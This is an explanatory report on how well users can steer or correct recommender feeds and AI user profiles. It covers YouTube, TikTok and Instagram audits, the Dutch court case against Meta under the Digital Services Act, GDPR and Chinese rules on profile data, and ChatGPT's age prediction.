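In *Does This Button Work?*, a Mozilla Foundation report, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested the same controls on volunteers' own accounts and concluded that they barely work. A browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to groups, which determined whether pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or did nothing. They then checked whether later recommendations were too similar to the video the volunteer had rejected.

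| Control | Scripted accounts: fall in unwanted homepage videos (Liu and colleagues) | Volunteers: similar recommendations prevented (Ricks and McCrosky) |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 88% | 11% |
| Remove from watch history | 77% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 49% | 43% |
| Dislike | 30% or 45%, depending on which video the account disliked | 12% |

Much of the gap probably comes from how often people pressed the button. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, 22,722 volunteers took part between December 2021 and June 2022, but only 6,147 of them rejected any videos. They rejected 30,314 videos, about five each, spread over many subjects. A scripted account could press "Not interested" up to 40 times on one subject in an afternoon.

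The volunteers also kept using YouTube as they liked, so one could reject a horror clip and watch another the next day. The scripted accounts never watched another video on the topic while they were pressing the button. Mozilla concedes that the volunteers' viewing might justify some of the recommendations it counted as bad.

The two studies also measured different things. Liu and colleagues measured a topic's share of the homepage immediately after the last press. Mozilla counted similar videos on the homepage and in the sidebar, sometimes months later. Both found that the controls had less effect in the sidebar.

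TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want it to* reported a YouTube spokesperson's objection that the controls are meant to block a particular video or channel, not a whole topic. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint that one press did not remove a subject. But in the audit, repeated presses did remove most of a subject, including videos from channels the account had not rejected. Users cannot tell from the words "Not interested" that one press has little effect but 40 presses have a large one.

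The volunteers' frustration makes more sense when the percentages are applied to a whole feed. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* estimates that, when the button did nothing, 2.3% of pairs of a rejected video and a later recommendation were too similar. The table's figures come from pairs that Mozilla selected partly because they were likely to be similar, but if the same proportions held overall, "Not interested" would lower the rate from 2.3% to 2.0%, a change too small to notice while scrolling. Mozilla also shows that three months after one volunteer deleted a video from their watch history about a grandmother who ate raw cookie dough, YouTube was still recommending videos in the same medical-horror genre.

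Making the button easier to find would help with at least part of the problem. Among volunteers who gave feedback no more than 50 times, those with Mozilla's one-click button gave it 50 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 23 times for those who had only YouTube's own menus. Pressing the button more often would also bring ordinary users closer to the conditions in which the scripted accounts succeeded.

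### Cloned accounts on TikTok

TikTok relies heavily on how long people watch, so a user can train the feed without meaning to. Boeker and Urman (2022) slightly overstate how hard this is to undo when they write, in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, that a user can undo a like but cannot "unwatch" a video. According to Search Engine Journal, users can delete videos from their TikTok watch history, which stops those videos from influencing future recommendations. But they have to know which videos led to the unwanted recommendations.

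Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested how well users can steer TikTok's main feed away from a topic. They ran the mobile app on simulated Android phones because most earlier audits had studied only the website. They chose three topics: cooking, which is common and mostly harmless; fitness, which can include extreme dieting and body-shaming; and sports betting, which is rarer and can reinforce an addiction.

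Each run had three phases of 200 videos. In the first, an account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results and then went through the main feed, watching every video on the topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds. TikTok adapted quickly. In the researchers' example runs, 89 of the 200 videos were on topic in the cooking run, 89 in the betting run and 76 in the fitness run. An account that skipped everything saw 17 videos about cooking, three about fitness and three about betting.

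The researchers then cloned the trained account. They had recorded the viewing data that the app sent to TikTok, and they resent it from four new accounts. TikTok treated the copies as if they had watched the videos themselves. In a check with cooking videos, the copies' feeds contained about as much cooking as the original's and far more than those of fresh accounts. Because the four copies started with the same history, the researchers could attribute later differences to the copies' behaviour, apart from TikTok's randomness.

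In the second phase, two copies skipped every video, which is an implicit signal of disinterest. The other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not interested". In the third phase, one copy from each pair kept signaling disinterest, while the other went back to watching videos on the topic. The researchers ran the experiment five times for each topic, for a total of 15 runs.

Skipping videos and pressing "Not interested" both reduced the topic's share of the feed. In a separate trial with cooking videos, cooking filled 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not interested". That last share was statistically indistinguishable from an untrained account's. In the main experiment, "Not interested" reduced the topic's share significantly more than skipping did in 10 of the 15 runs. The researchers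 found no significant difference between the two in the other five.

"Not interested" worked even though the accounts had just watched the videos in full, so the explicit signal outweighed a strong implicit one. But the option is hard to find, because users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video, and neither is an obvious way to complain about a video.

### When the account watches again

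Kaplan and colleagues call the topic's return in the third phase a "relapse". They counted a relapse whenever the account that had resumed watching the topic received significantly more videos on it than its twin, which was still objecting.

| Topic | Runs with a return after skipping | Runs with a return after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
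| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All topics | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

If the twin got 10 betting videos out of 200, the other account had to get at least 25 for the run to count as a "relapse". Some of the other runs may therefore have involved a smaller return of betting videos, too small to detect in 200 videos.

An account also couldn't watch the topic again unless TikTok showed it. By the end of the second phase, "Not interested" had left some accounts with few such videos, and betting videos were scarce to begin with. This could explain part of the difference between the columns, and part of the lower numbers for betting, even if TikTok gave the objections no lasting weight. TikTok's special rules for gambling content may also have contributed.

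Whether the topic's return is a mistake depends on the person. Someone who was sick of cooking videos in March may want them in June. If she starts watching them to the end, a feed that still withheld them because of an old button press would be using an outdated estimate of her preferences. The scripted accounts also gave TikTok little evidence of other interests, because they skipped everything except the topic. A real user would probably have found something else to watch, and the topic might then have returned less strongly.

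A man trying to give up gambling could produce the same record. He presses "Not interested" on betting videos for a week, then has a bad evening and watches five of them. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the viewing came from System 1, which is impulsive, and the button presses came from System 2, which is deliberate. If the feed treats the latest viewing as the better evidence, it will recommend more betting videos when he is least able to resist the impulse he was trying to control.

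The two users differ in how much harm an error would do, so the rule from Elkan's paper applies. Suppose that showing betting videos to someone who is trying to quit is 20 times as bad as withholding them from someone whose interest has returned. The feed should then bring back betting videos only if it is at least 95% sure that the interest is genuine. For cooking, where the two errors are about equally bad, 50% would be enough. Five watched videos might therefore be enough evidence to bring back cooking videos but far too little to bring back betting videos.

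The feed could also ask the user, as LookOut did when it was unsure. For cooking videos, a message such as "You said you didn't want cooking videos. Has that changed?" would be enough. Asking about gambling videos is riskier, because the user may be having a bad evening when they answer. Delaying the change by a day would be safer.

Even when "Not interested" works, users have to see the content before they can reject it. In the cooking trial, each account that used the button still received nine or ten cooking videos out of 200. That is tolerable for recipes, but the same number of videos promoting betting tips or crash diets could be enough to cause the harm the user was trying to avoid.

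TikTok's keyword filter removes videos from the feed if they carry words or hashtags the user has listed. It applies a rule to videos instead of estimating what the user wants, so later viewing should not weaken it. But it depends on labels, and Kaplan and colleagues note that many videos have no hashtags and that some creators use coded spellings to avoid suppression.

TikTok may also have changed since these experiments. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reran earlier audits after three years and found substantially different results. Small changes in how the scripted accounts behaved also altered the results, and data obtained from TikTok suggested that in some audits the recommender may not have used explicit actions at all. Kaplan and colleagues accept that real users may see weaker effects than their accounts did. Even a statistically significant reduction can disappoint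 a user who wanted the topic gone.

### What a reset clears

Users can discard what the feed has learned about them instead of objecting to one video at a time. According to ChannelX's *New feature to refresh TikTok For You feed* (2023), TikTok announced a way to refresh the main feed in March 2023, for people whose recommendations no longer seemed relevant or varied enough. The new feed starts with popular videos and adapts as users interact with it, according to the TikTok screen reproduced by Dave's Computer Tips. The refresh does not affect the feed of accounts the user follows, the profile or the inbox, and the user cannot undo it.

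Instagram began testing a similar feature in November 2024. Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024) explains that it clears the user's recommendations in Explore, Reels and the main feed. Instagram then personalizes them again based on the posts and accounts the user interacts with. According to Fortune (2024), the reset does not delete the user's data or change how Meta serves advertisements. A person with a gambling problem could therefore reset the feed and still receive betting advertisements.

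The user also still follows the same accounts. Instagram lets users review them during the reset, which matters because someone who still follows ten betting tipsters will soon give the new feed the same evidence they gave the old one.

Resetting a feed may discard useful corrections along with the errors. The how-to site TechWiser reports that Instagram's reset also clears the user's "Not Interested" choices. If that is right, someone who has spent months rejecting diet videos would lose those corrections by resetting the feed to get rid of something else.

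A reset returns the user to a cold start, when the feed defaults to whatever is popular. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, an untrained TikTok account that skipped everything still saw three betting videos in 200. A user who lingers on those three could start the same process again. None of the audits described here tested a reset, so there is no independent measurement of how completely it clears old preferences on either platform or how soon an old topic returns.

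### Lists of interests that users can edit

Buttons and resets let users react to a feed without seeing what it has inferred about them. Some newer tools use named topics. TikTok's guide *Control your scroll*, hosted by Netsafe, describes a "Manage Topics" page where users can choose to see more or less of a subject. Instagram goes further by showing each user a list of the interests it has inferred.

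Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes this list, Your Algorithm. The list appeared in the US in December 2025 for Reels, Instagram's short videos. By June 2026 it covered recommendations across the app for users worldwide, in English. Users see a summary of the topics Instagram infers they care about, and can type in what they want more or less of. A recommended post may carry a label such as "From Running" to show which interest led to it.

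*CLEAR*, a paper by the company's engineers (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, October 2026), describes how the system works. A language model reads a condensed record of the user's recent activity and proposes interests in ordinary words. The software then searches the user's history for evidence of each interest and drops any with fewer than three supporting events. It stores the user's own additions and removals separately, so that later inferences cannot overwrite them. This is a real advance on a button press whose effect may fade when the user's behaviour changes.

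Guo and colleagues asked 393 users to judge 7,261 of the interests on their lists, and the users rated about 88.5% of them accurate. That leaves about two wrong interests per person, out of roughly 18. In 41% of the rejections, the user had viewed the content without being interested in it, and in another 29%, the interest was a passing one. The three-event rule can't prevent the first kind of error, because a person can watch three videos on something she dislikes.

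The accuracy figure also covers only the interests that users could see. The rest of what the recommender has learned remains hidden, and users cannot delete a hidden inference even if it influences the feed. In one test, requiring three supporting events instead of none raised the share of correct interests from 70% to 77% but cut the share of the user's interests that the system retained from 46% to 29%. Both shares are approximate because a language model wrote the reference list for this test.

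Adding an interest clearly works. On the day users added new topics, Instagram showed them at least one matching video for 80% of those topics on average. In a randomized experiment, switching off the system that acts on added topics lowered a similar measure by 33.5 percentage points.

There is much less evidence on removing a topic than on adding one, although removal matters more for safety. Guo and colleagues tested a stronger filter that also pushes down videos similar to the unwanted topic. Compared with the ordinary filter, it reduced the share of removed topics that reappeared by 12% on the first day and 24% at 28 days. They do not report what share reappeared under the ordinary filter. If half did within 28 days, a 24% reduction would still leave 38% coming back. If only 5% did, it would leave fewer than 4%. Removal is also harder than addition because it fails if even one matching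 video appears, while one is enough to satisfy someone who asked for a topic.

People liked videos that matched their stated interests more often than other recommendations (11.6% vs. 9.9%), but spent about 10% less time on each. These simple comparisons do not prove that the list caused the difference, but they suggest that a company that ranked videos purely by viewing time would have a reason to give people less of what they asked for.

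All of these figures come from Meta. Outside research gives some reason for caution but does not test the tool itself. *Behind the Feed* (2026) examined 210 labels, explanations and controls on six social platforms and found that users could verify little of what they were told. *SteerEval* (2026), which tests recommenders that work from written profiles, says it is still unclear whether current methods follow users' edits. Earlier tests had some success with broad attributes such as film genres, but *SteerEval*'s motivating example is a person who needs to avoid a specific trigger, a much narrower request.

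No independent audit of Your Algorithm appears to exist yet. Kaplan and colleagues' method would suit it well, if researchers can make it work on Instagram. They could give several cloned accounts the same history of betting videos, remove betting from the list on half of them and count the betting videos each account receives. They could then have the accounts watch a few betting videos to test whether the removal still works after the kind of lapse that brought the topic back on TikTok.

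## Feed settings that revert, and legal rights over a profile

When a user chooses to see posts in date order, the software only has to store that choice. It does not have to estimate what the user wants, as a recommender does when it treats a press of "not interested" as one more piece of evidence. Facebook and Instagram have offered date order since March 2022, but until January 2026 they did not save the choice for Dutch users, whose feeds went back to the default whenever they closed the app.

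### How the choice disappeared

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over its feed settings in September 2025. According to *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), an extract from the group's summons, every user started on a profiled feed, which ranks posts using evidence such as clicks, searches, likes and viewing. On Instagram for Android, the alternative was in a menu behind the Instagram logo, but nothing indicated that the logo was a menu. On iPhones, a small "v" beside "For you" indicated the menu. Facebook users had to find a separate settings menu.

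A user who found the option could not keep it on, because closing and reopening the app brought back the profiled feed. She also had to return to that feed to read her direct messages. Reels reset in the same way. If she sorted the comments under one post by date, the comments under the next post were profiled again.

Suppose a user has to switch away from the feed she rejected each time she opens Instagram. If she opens it ten times a day and remembers to switch nine times out of ten, she still spends about 30 sessions a month in that feed. If she is trying to stop gambling and her profile records that she watches betting videos, each of those sessions could lead her to lapse. Switching feeds does not erase the profile, so the feed that comes back still reflects her old habits.

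Bits of Freedom (2025) argues that Meta has a financial reason to prefer the profiled feed, where it can show more advertisements based on interests and behaviour. The 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues gives this some support, because people assigned to chronological feeds spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram.

### Three articles of the Digital Services Act

The main law in the case was the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. Article 38 requires the largest platforms, including Facebook and Instagram, to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means automated processing that evaluates a person, including their preferences and interests. A feed in date order or a list of the most popular posts in the country would meet the requirement.

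Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why. If a platform offers several ways of ordering posts, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the section where the posts appear. The explanation only has to cover the system in general, so a platform can disclose that viewing time counts heavily without telling a particular user that it has classed her as a betting fan.

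Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Lawyers and designers call these dark patterns. *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, quotes the act's preamble, which includes practices that distort choices "either on purpose or in effect". A court therefore doesn't need proof that a company meant to distort its users' choices.

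### What the court ordered

On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta in summary proceedings, which produce quick, provisional decisions on urgent matters. It issued two orders, which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) later restated. Meta had to keep a user's choice of a feed not based on profiling when the user moved to another section or closed and reopened the app. It also had to make that option directly and easily accessible on Instagram's Android home page, on Facebook's home page and in Reels on both platforms. If Meta did not comply within two weeks, it would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

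Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning. Selecting an unprofiled feed "requires an active action", and the court found it implausible that a user who merely moves around the app means to undo that selection. Making people choose again at every visit did not fit the wording of Article 27. It also caused "choice fatigue", which made the design a dark pattern under Article 25.

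The Bayesian arithmetic from the start of the report leads to the same conclusion. People close the app and read their messages whether or not they want the profiled feed. Behaviour that is equally likely either way is no evidence of whether a user wants the feed, so it cannot justify overriding an explicit choice.

The court did not decide whether Meta could give the unprofiled feed a poorer interface, such as one without direct messages. DLA Piper explains that Bits of Freedom had not asked for an order on that point.

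### Meta's defence and what happened next

Meta argued that any order should last only until the Dutch elections on 29 October 2025, and that the changes would take six to twelve months. An order on those terms would have had no effect, because it would have expired long before Meta finished the changes. Bits of Freedom had said that two weeks would be enough, since X, Bluesky and LinkedIn already kept users' feed settings.

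By late October, Meta had shortened its estimate and told the appeal court that it could finish by 31 January 2026. It said the changes affected the core of both systems and needed testing and approval from Apple and Google. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) accepted that a faster temporary fix would carry greater risks, and suspended enforcement until 31 December. Meta reported making the changes on 6 January, about three months after the ruling. This was much longer than two weeks, but about half the shortest period Meta had first estimated.

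Meta also argued that EU regulators, not national courts, should handle the matter. Rejo Zenger of Bits of Freedom replied in *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement* (Jahangir, 2025) that courts and regulators have parallel powers and neither takes precedence. Meta's objection has some practical basis, though, because the same app can now behave differently in neighbouring countries.

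Before the appeal ruling of 10 March 2026, Meta withdrew its challenge to the finding that it had broken the DSA, but said it would contest the finding in full proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, because Meta would have reached the old limit too soon for it to be enough of an incentive. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old €5 million limit in 50 days. The court rejected a smaller argument by Bits of Freedom about the "v" on iPhones, which the court considered a familiar symbol for a menu.

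About 4% of users were not due to see the changes until mid-March. Meta attributed the delay to bugs and other technical problems. In its summons, Bits of Freedom estimated that 9.9 million Dutch people use Facebook and 8.2 million use Instagram, so 4% would be roughly 400,000 Facebook users and 330,000 Instagram users. The penalty also applies to partial failures, so if a court counted this delay as one, Meta would owe €7.4 million for the 74 days from 1 January to 15 March.

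Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported in August that Meta now appears to comply with all the orders. This is fairly strong evidence, since Bits of Freedom had an incentive to look for breaches. Its staff had tested the apps repeatedly for months, but found the results hard to interpret because Meta was releasing the changes in stages and showing different groups different versions of the same screen. An old menu could be an experiment, a bug or a violation. Bits of Freedom and Meta still disagree about whether Meta met the deadline. Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will consider whether the lower courts applied the law correctly.

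The ruling covers only the Netherlands. A decision for the rest of the EU may come from Ireland, where Meta has its European subsidiary. Four organisations, including Bits of Freedom, complained to the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, in April 2025, according to EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026). Thirteen months later, the regulator announced in *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026) that it would examine whether dark patterns keep people from choosing a feed that isn't based on profiling.

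Meta denied any breach (Brandstätter, 2026, *Meta under two Irish DSA probes over recommenders, interface design*). In July it asked a court to halt Coimisiún na Meán's investigations (The Irish Times, 2026, *Facebook parent Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations*). The Irish High Court rejected a challenge to the same regulator's investigation of X in November. The judge intended that decision to allow shorter judgments in other cases (The Irish Times, 2026, *High Court rejects Elon Musk’s ‘lead’ challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigation*), which may include Meta's.

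### Seeing the profile

An unprofiled feed lets users avoid their profile, but it doesn't show them what the profile contains. To find out, they have to use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and to know why the company uses the data and where it got them. The company normally has a month to reply.

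Personal data include any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that the term covers opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers. A profile entry such as "interested in betting" is also an assessment of a person, so the user should be able to obtain it.

Access requests are most useful when the user model consists of words. Researchers have used them to obtain the memories ChatGPT stored about people. A recommender may represent each user as several hundred numbers that mean nothing individually, and users would learn very little from a copy of them. Companies can also withhold some information to protect trade secrets, although under the GDPR's preamble they should not use this as a reason to refuse everything.

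Getting a company to disclose all the data it holds about a user can take years of persistence or a lawsuit. On 14 April 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of a man who wanted to see the data X held about him. Dutch members of parliament Kathmann and Dassen (2026) then asked the government, in *Vragen van de leden Kathmann (GroenLinks-PvdA) en Dassen (Volt)*, how anyone would check that X obeyed, given that it had refused before. Their question is fair because a user who doesn't know what data a company holds cannot tell whether its reply is complete.

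### Whether a guess can be inaccurate

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. This right is much harder to apply to a guess about a preference than to a wrong date of birth, because the company can reply that it never stated a fact.

Suppose a video platform records a 70% probability that a man is interested in betting. He dislikes betting, but his brother watched several betting videos on the man's phone. If the software calculated the 70% correctly from the viewing history, the record is accurate as a record of that calculation. On a narrow reading of Article 16, the man could correct the history by pointing out that his brother watched the videos, but he could not simply replace the platform's estimate with his own.

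The EU's data protection regulators took a position between the two in their 2018 guidelines on profiling. They said the right to correction covers the resulting profile or score as well as the data behind it. But they also said that if a computer at a doctor's surgery places a patient in the group most likely to get heart disease, that profile is not necessarily inaccurate even if the patient never develops it, because the profile may be statistically correct. The patient could still add a statement to the record, based for instance on a more thorough examination.

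The patient does not know whether he will develop heart disease, whereas the man can say today that he dislikes betting. He could be wrong about himself, as many of the students in Basu and colleagues' driving study were, but his word is still better evidence than a few videos on a shared phone.

*Nowak* suggests judging accuracy by the purpose of the data, which is a more useful test. A candidate's wrong answer in an exam is not inaccurate data, because the script is meant to record what the candidate knew. If a feed keeps a list of interests to show people what they want, "interested in betting" is inaccurate for anyone who doesn't want betting videos. If the purpose is to predict what people will watch, the same entry may be accurate for a man who is trying to quit and keeps relapsing. His right to correction would then depend on whether the list is meant to record impulses or considered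 preferences, a distinction Kleinberg and colleagues draw. The company has an advantage in such a dispute because it writes the statement of purpose.

The 70% could also be too high because the software is poorly calibrated, but the man can't prove this from his own case. He would need the records of many other people with the same viewing history, which he has no right to see.

In 2019, the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a "right to reasonable inferences". For high-risk inferences, a company would have to show in advance that its data are relevant and its methods reliable. This would place the burden of proof on the company, which has the evidence, but the EU has not adopted the proposal. The GDPR already requires companies to keep personal data up to date where necessary, even if no one complains. That should help with outdated interests, though a court would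 have to accept that an old inference can become inaccurate.

### China's rule on user tags

Article 17 of China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 1 March 2022, requires services to let users select or delete the tags about their personal characteristics that the algorithm uses to make recommendations. Users do not have to show that a tag is wrong. A man who is drawn to betting but wishes he weren't can delete an accurate betting tag, which Article 16 of the GDPR would not clearly allow.

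The same article requires services to offer either an option that does not target personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch off algorithmic recommendation. If a user switches it off, the service must stop it immediately. Article 10 forbids services from recording keywords from illegal or harmful content as a user's interests, which protects even users who never open the settings.

The right to delete tags covers only tags, but much of what a modern recommender has learned may be stored as unlabeled numbers. The article also doesn't explicitly require that a deleted tag stay deleted. If the software infers "betting" again from the next three videos, the user has to delete the tag again, which is the same kind of repeated chore that the Amsterdam court objected to.

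China's existing rule did not end the problem either. In November 2024, the country's internet regulator began a campaign against feeds that keep people hooked with near-identical content. It told platforms not to force users to choose interest tags, and repeated an earlier instruction not to turn harmful content into tags.

### Who uses these rights

There is little public evidence of how many people use these options. According to Fabbri, the European Commission was still seeking outside researchers in August 2025 to find out, among other things, how often users switch to an unprofiled feed. Lack of awareness is probably an obstacle, since almost half of the YouTube users Liu and colleagues surveyed did not know about the site's "Not interested" button.

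Critics of such rights object that they leave the work to the user. A person with profiles at 20 companies who spent half an hour a year on each, requesting the data, reading it and asking for corrections, would spend ten hours a year, and the companies would keep making new guesses. People who are ill, busy or in the middle of a gambling relapse are the least likely to do this work, although a wrong or unwanted inference may harm them most.

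The Amsterdam order meets part of this objection by reducing the work to a single choice, but it doesn't help people who never make that choice. Making the unprofiled feed the default would reach them, but it would also impose that feed on many people who are content with the profiled one. In Milli and colleagues' study, readers liked the algorithm's selection slightly more than the chronological one overall.

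A right can still be valuable even if few people use it. Millions of Dutch users can now keep their choice of feed because one organisation went to court, though most of them took no action themselves. This kind of enforcement depends on a few groups being able to afford a lawsuit. Zenger told Jahangir that Bits of Freedom had to raise substantial funds quickly to pay its lawyers, and that a group that loses may have to pay the platform's lawyers as well.

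## What an assistant assumes about a user it does not know

A new user gains little from the right to see or correct their profile, because the company holds almost no information about them yet. A chat assistant still has to answer their first question, and its answer depends on assumptions about who is asking. The two assumptions that matter most for safety are that the user is an adult and that they have no condition that would make ordinary advice dangerous.

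### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI began predicting the ages of ChatGPT users in January 2026. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four signals: the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active and how their usage changes over time. The company's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, as it stood in late November, adds the general topics the user talks about. Apart from the stated age, these signals are all implicit and weak. For example, a question about algebra homework at four in the afternoon could come from a pupil, a parent or a teacher.

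If the system classes a user as under 18, they get a version of ChatGPT that limits graphic violence, romantic or sexual role play, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. OpenAI said in January that it would default to this safer version when it was not confident about someone's age or had incomplete information. In August, OpenAI announced in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that the under-18 version would also include a tutoring mode and reminders to take breaks.

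OpenAI's prediction of a user's age can overrule the date of birth they gave at sign-up. The prediction can also change later, so OpenAI may move an adult to the teen version after months on the ordinary one. It then sends them an email and a prompt to verify their age. Users can see their age category in the settings but can't edit it. To correct it, an adult has to send a live selfie, a photo of a government ID or both to Persona, an outside verification company. Once Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops predicting their age.

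In January, OpenAI promised misclassified adults that they would always have a fast, simple way to verify their age. However, according to the November help page, adults whom an updated prediction has moved to the teen version can verify at any time, but others have to check whether their account is eligible. A bug in the mobile apps was also showing the verification option to people who couldn't use it.

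### Two kinds of error

According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder, the system classed about 12% of minors as adults, and about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. If that rate applied to all of them, the system would misclassify about 12 million. The number who get the adult version is probably smaller, because some teenagers give their real age at sign-up.

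There appears to be no public figure for how often the opposite error occurs, where an adult is treated as a teenager. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were getting stuck in the teen version, but complaints aren't enough to determine how common this is.

Without that second rate, nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether the system is cautious enough or too cautious. The table shows three hypothetical settings of the same system, assuming that 100,000 of every million users are under 18, roughly in line with the reported figures. The middle setting uses the reported 12%, but all the other error rates are invented.

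| Setting | Minors missed | Adults misclassified | Minors in the adult version, per million users | Adults in the teen version, per million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 25% | 1% | 25,000 | 9,000 |
| Middle | 12% | 5% | 12,000 | 45,000 |
| Cautious | 4% | 15% | 4,000 | 135,000 |

Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one protects 13,000 more minors and restricts 36,000 more adults, or about three adults for each additional minor protected. Moving from the middle setting to the cautious one protects only 8,000 more minors and restricts 90,000 more adults, or about 11 for each. This second move is worthwhile only if missing a minor is more than about 11 times as bad as restricting an adult. On the cautious setting, most people in the teen version would be adults.

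A miss rate for minors that is tolerable when the adult version only permits bloodier fiction may be unacceptable when it permits erotica. Sherwood News reports that the 12% figure alarmed people inside OpenAI when the company was planning an "adult mode" with erotic content. OpenAI's mental health advisers unanimously opposed the plan, and the company later postponed the launch indefinitely.

The correction process also works much better for adults misclassified as teenagers than for teenagers misclassified as adults. A misclassified adult loses something and so has a reason to complain, while a 15-year-old with the adult version has good reason not to report the error. OpenAI notifies any linked parent when an account is about to lose its teen protections, but a parent who knows this is a mistake can't correct it, because only the teenager can verify their age. The errors that remain will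 therefore tend to be teenagers treated as adults, which the cautious default was supposed to prevent.

### Accounts that claimed to be 19 and talked like 13

*ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested whether ChatGPT would notice a child using an adult account. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds but wrote as young teenagers, sending about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days. They talked about puberty, locker combinations, summer camp and middle-school homework, and some said outright that they were 13.

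ChatGPT did not move any of the accounts to the teen version or ask any of the users to verify their age, yet its replies sometimes correctly gave the user's age as 13. The correct age was available when ChatGPT produced those replies, but the part of the system that applies the protections did not act on it. A parent who saw such a reply could easily conclude that the protections were on.

The test doesn't give a miss rate, because the accounts were at most a week old and the system may need a longer history. But OpenAI said it would default to the safer version when information is incomplete, as it is for a week-old account. Typing an age of 19 into a form is apparently enough to keep the system from applying that default.

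Alerts to parents also seemed to depend on an account's history. Common Sense Media created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent's account and had testers explicitly discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. The few alerts that arrived in other tests came from accounts with weeks of such conversations. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, which may explain some of the missing alerts, but the testers found that some accounts had been linked for longer.

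A cautious default also helps only if the restricted version is safer. Psychiatrists had marked 201 prompts as calling for a crisis resource. On these prompts, 33% of responses to 13-year-olds' accounts named a crisis hotline before the August launch, and 23% did afterwards. The share that told the child to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not have caused either change.

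### Objections on privacy and autonomy

Some adults object to having to prove their age at all. One user quoted by TechRadar understood OpenAI's reasons but wanted a less invasive method, and said they would delete their account if the company asked for a selfie. Biometric Update, a trade publication, criticised OpenAI for calling the process "fast" and "simple" without plainly labelling it as biometric age verification.

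OpenAI replies that it puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers. It concedes that asking adults for ID is a "privacy compromise" but considers it worthwhile. It says Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days and OpenAI never receives either, though it receives a date of birth or an estimated age. Adults who don't want to verify their age can keep using the teen version, which has no advertisements.

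These replies address the handling of documents better than the prediction itself. OpenAI predicts users' ages from what they talk about and when, and the main way for users to stop this is to verify their age. A user who doesn't want the company to infer their age must therefore either show their face or an ID to another company or email an objection. The help page doesn't promise that an objection will stop the predictions.

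The autonomy objection is strongest for adults, such as a novelist writing a violent scene, who need what the teen version limits and either have no accepted ID or don't trust Persona with it. Most other adults probably lose little. Asking every user for ID would greatly reduce both kinds of error, but everyone would then face the loss of privacy that now falls mainly on people the system misclassifies.

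### Advice that is safe for most people

Besides a user's age, an assistant may not know about their health conditions. A plan for fasting 16 hours a day is reasonable for many healthy adults but could be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. If that person doesn't mention the disorder, their request may be worded exactly like a healthy adult's.

*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu et al., 2025) calls this problem "personalized safety" and introduces PENGUIN, a benchmark of 14,000 scenarios in seven sensitive domains, including health, finance and relationships. Each scenario has one version with the user's background and one without. Across six language models, adding the background raised the average safety score by 43.2%, from about 2.8 to about 4.0 on a five-point scale.

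An assistant can't ask each user for every background fact, so the researchers also built RAISE, which decides what to ask first. Before anyone uses the assistant, a search program tries asking for facts in different orders, scores the resulting answers and concentrates on the most promising orders. When a user asks a question, the assistant looks up an order that worked for similar questions and asks for the first fact on the list. After each reply, it decides whether it knows enough to answer. RAISE raised safety scores by up to 31.6% while asking an average of 2.7 questions. However, the replies came from the benchmark's stored profiles, so no simulated user lied or refused to answer.

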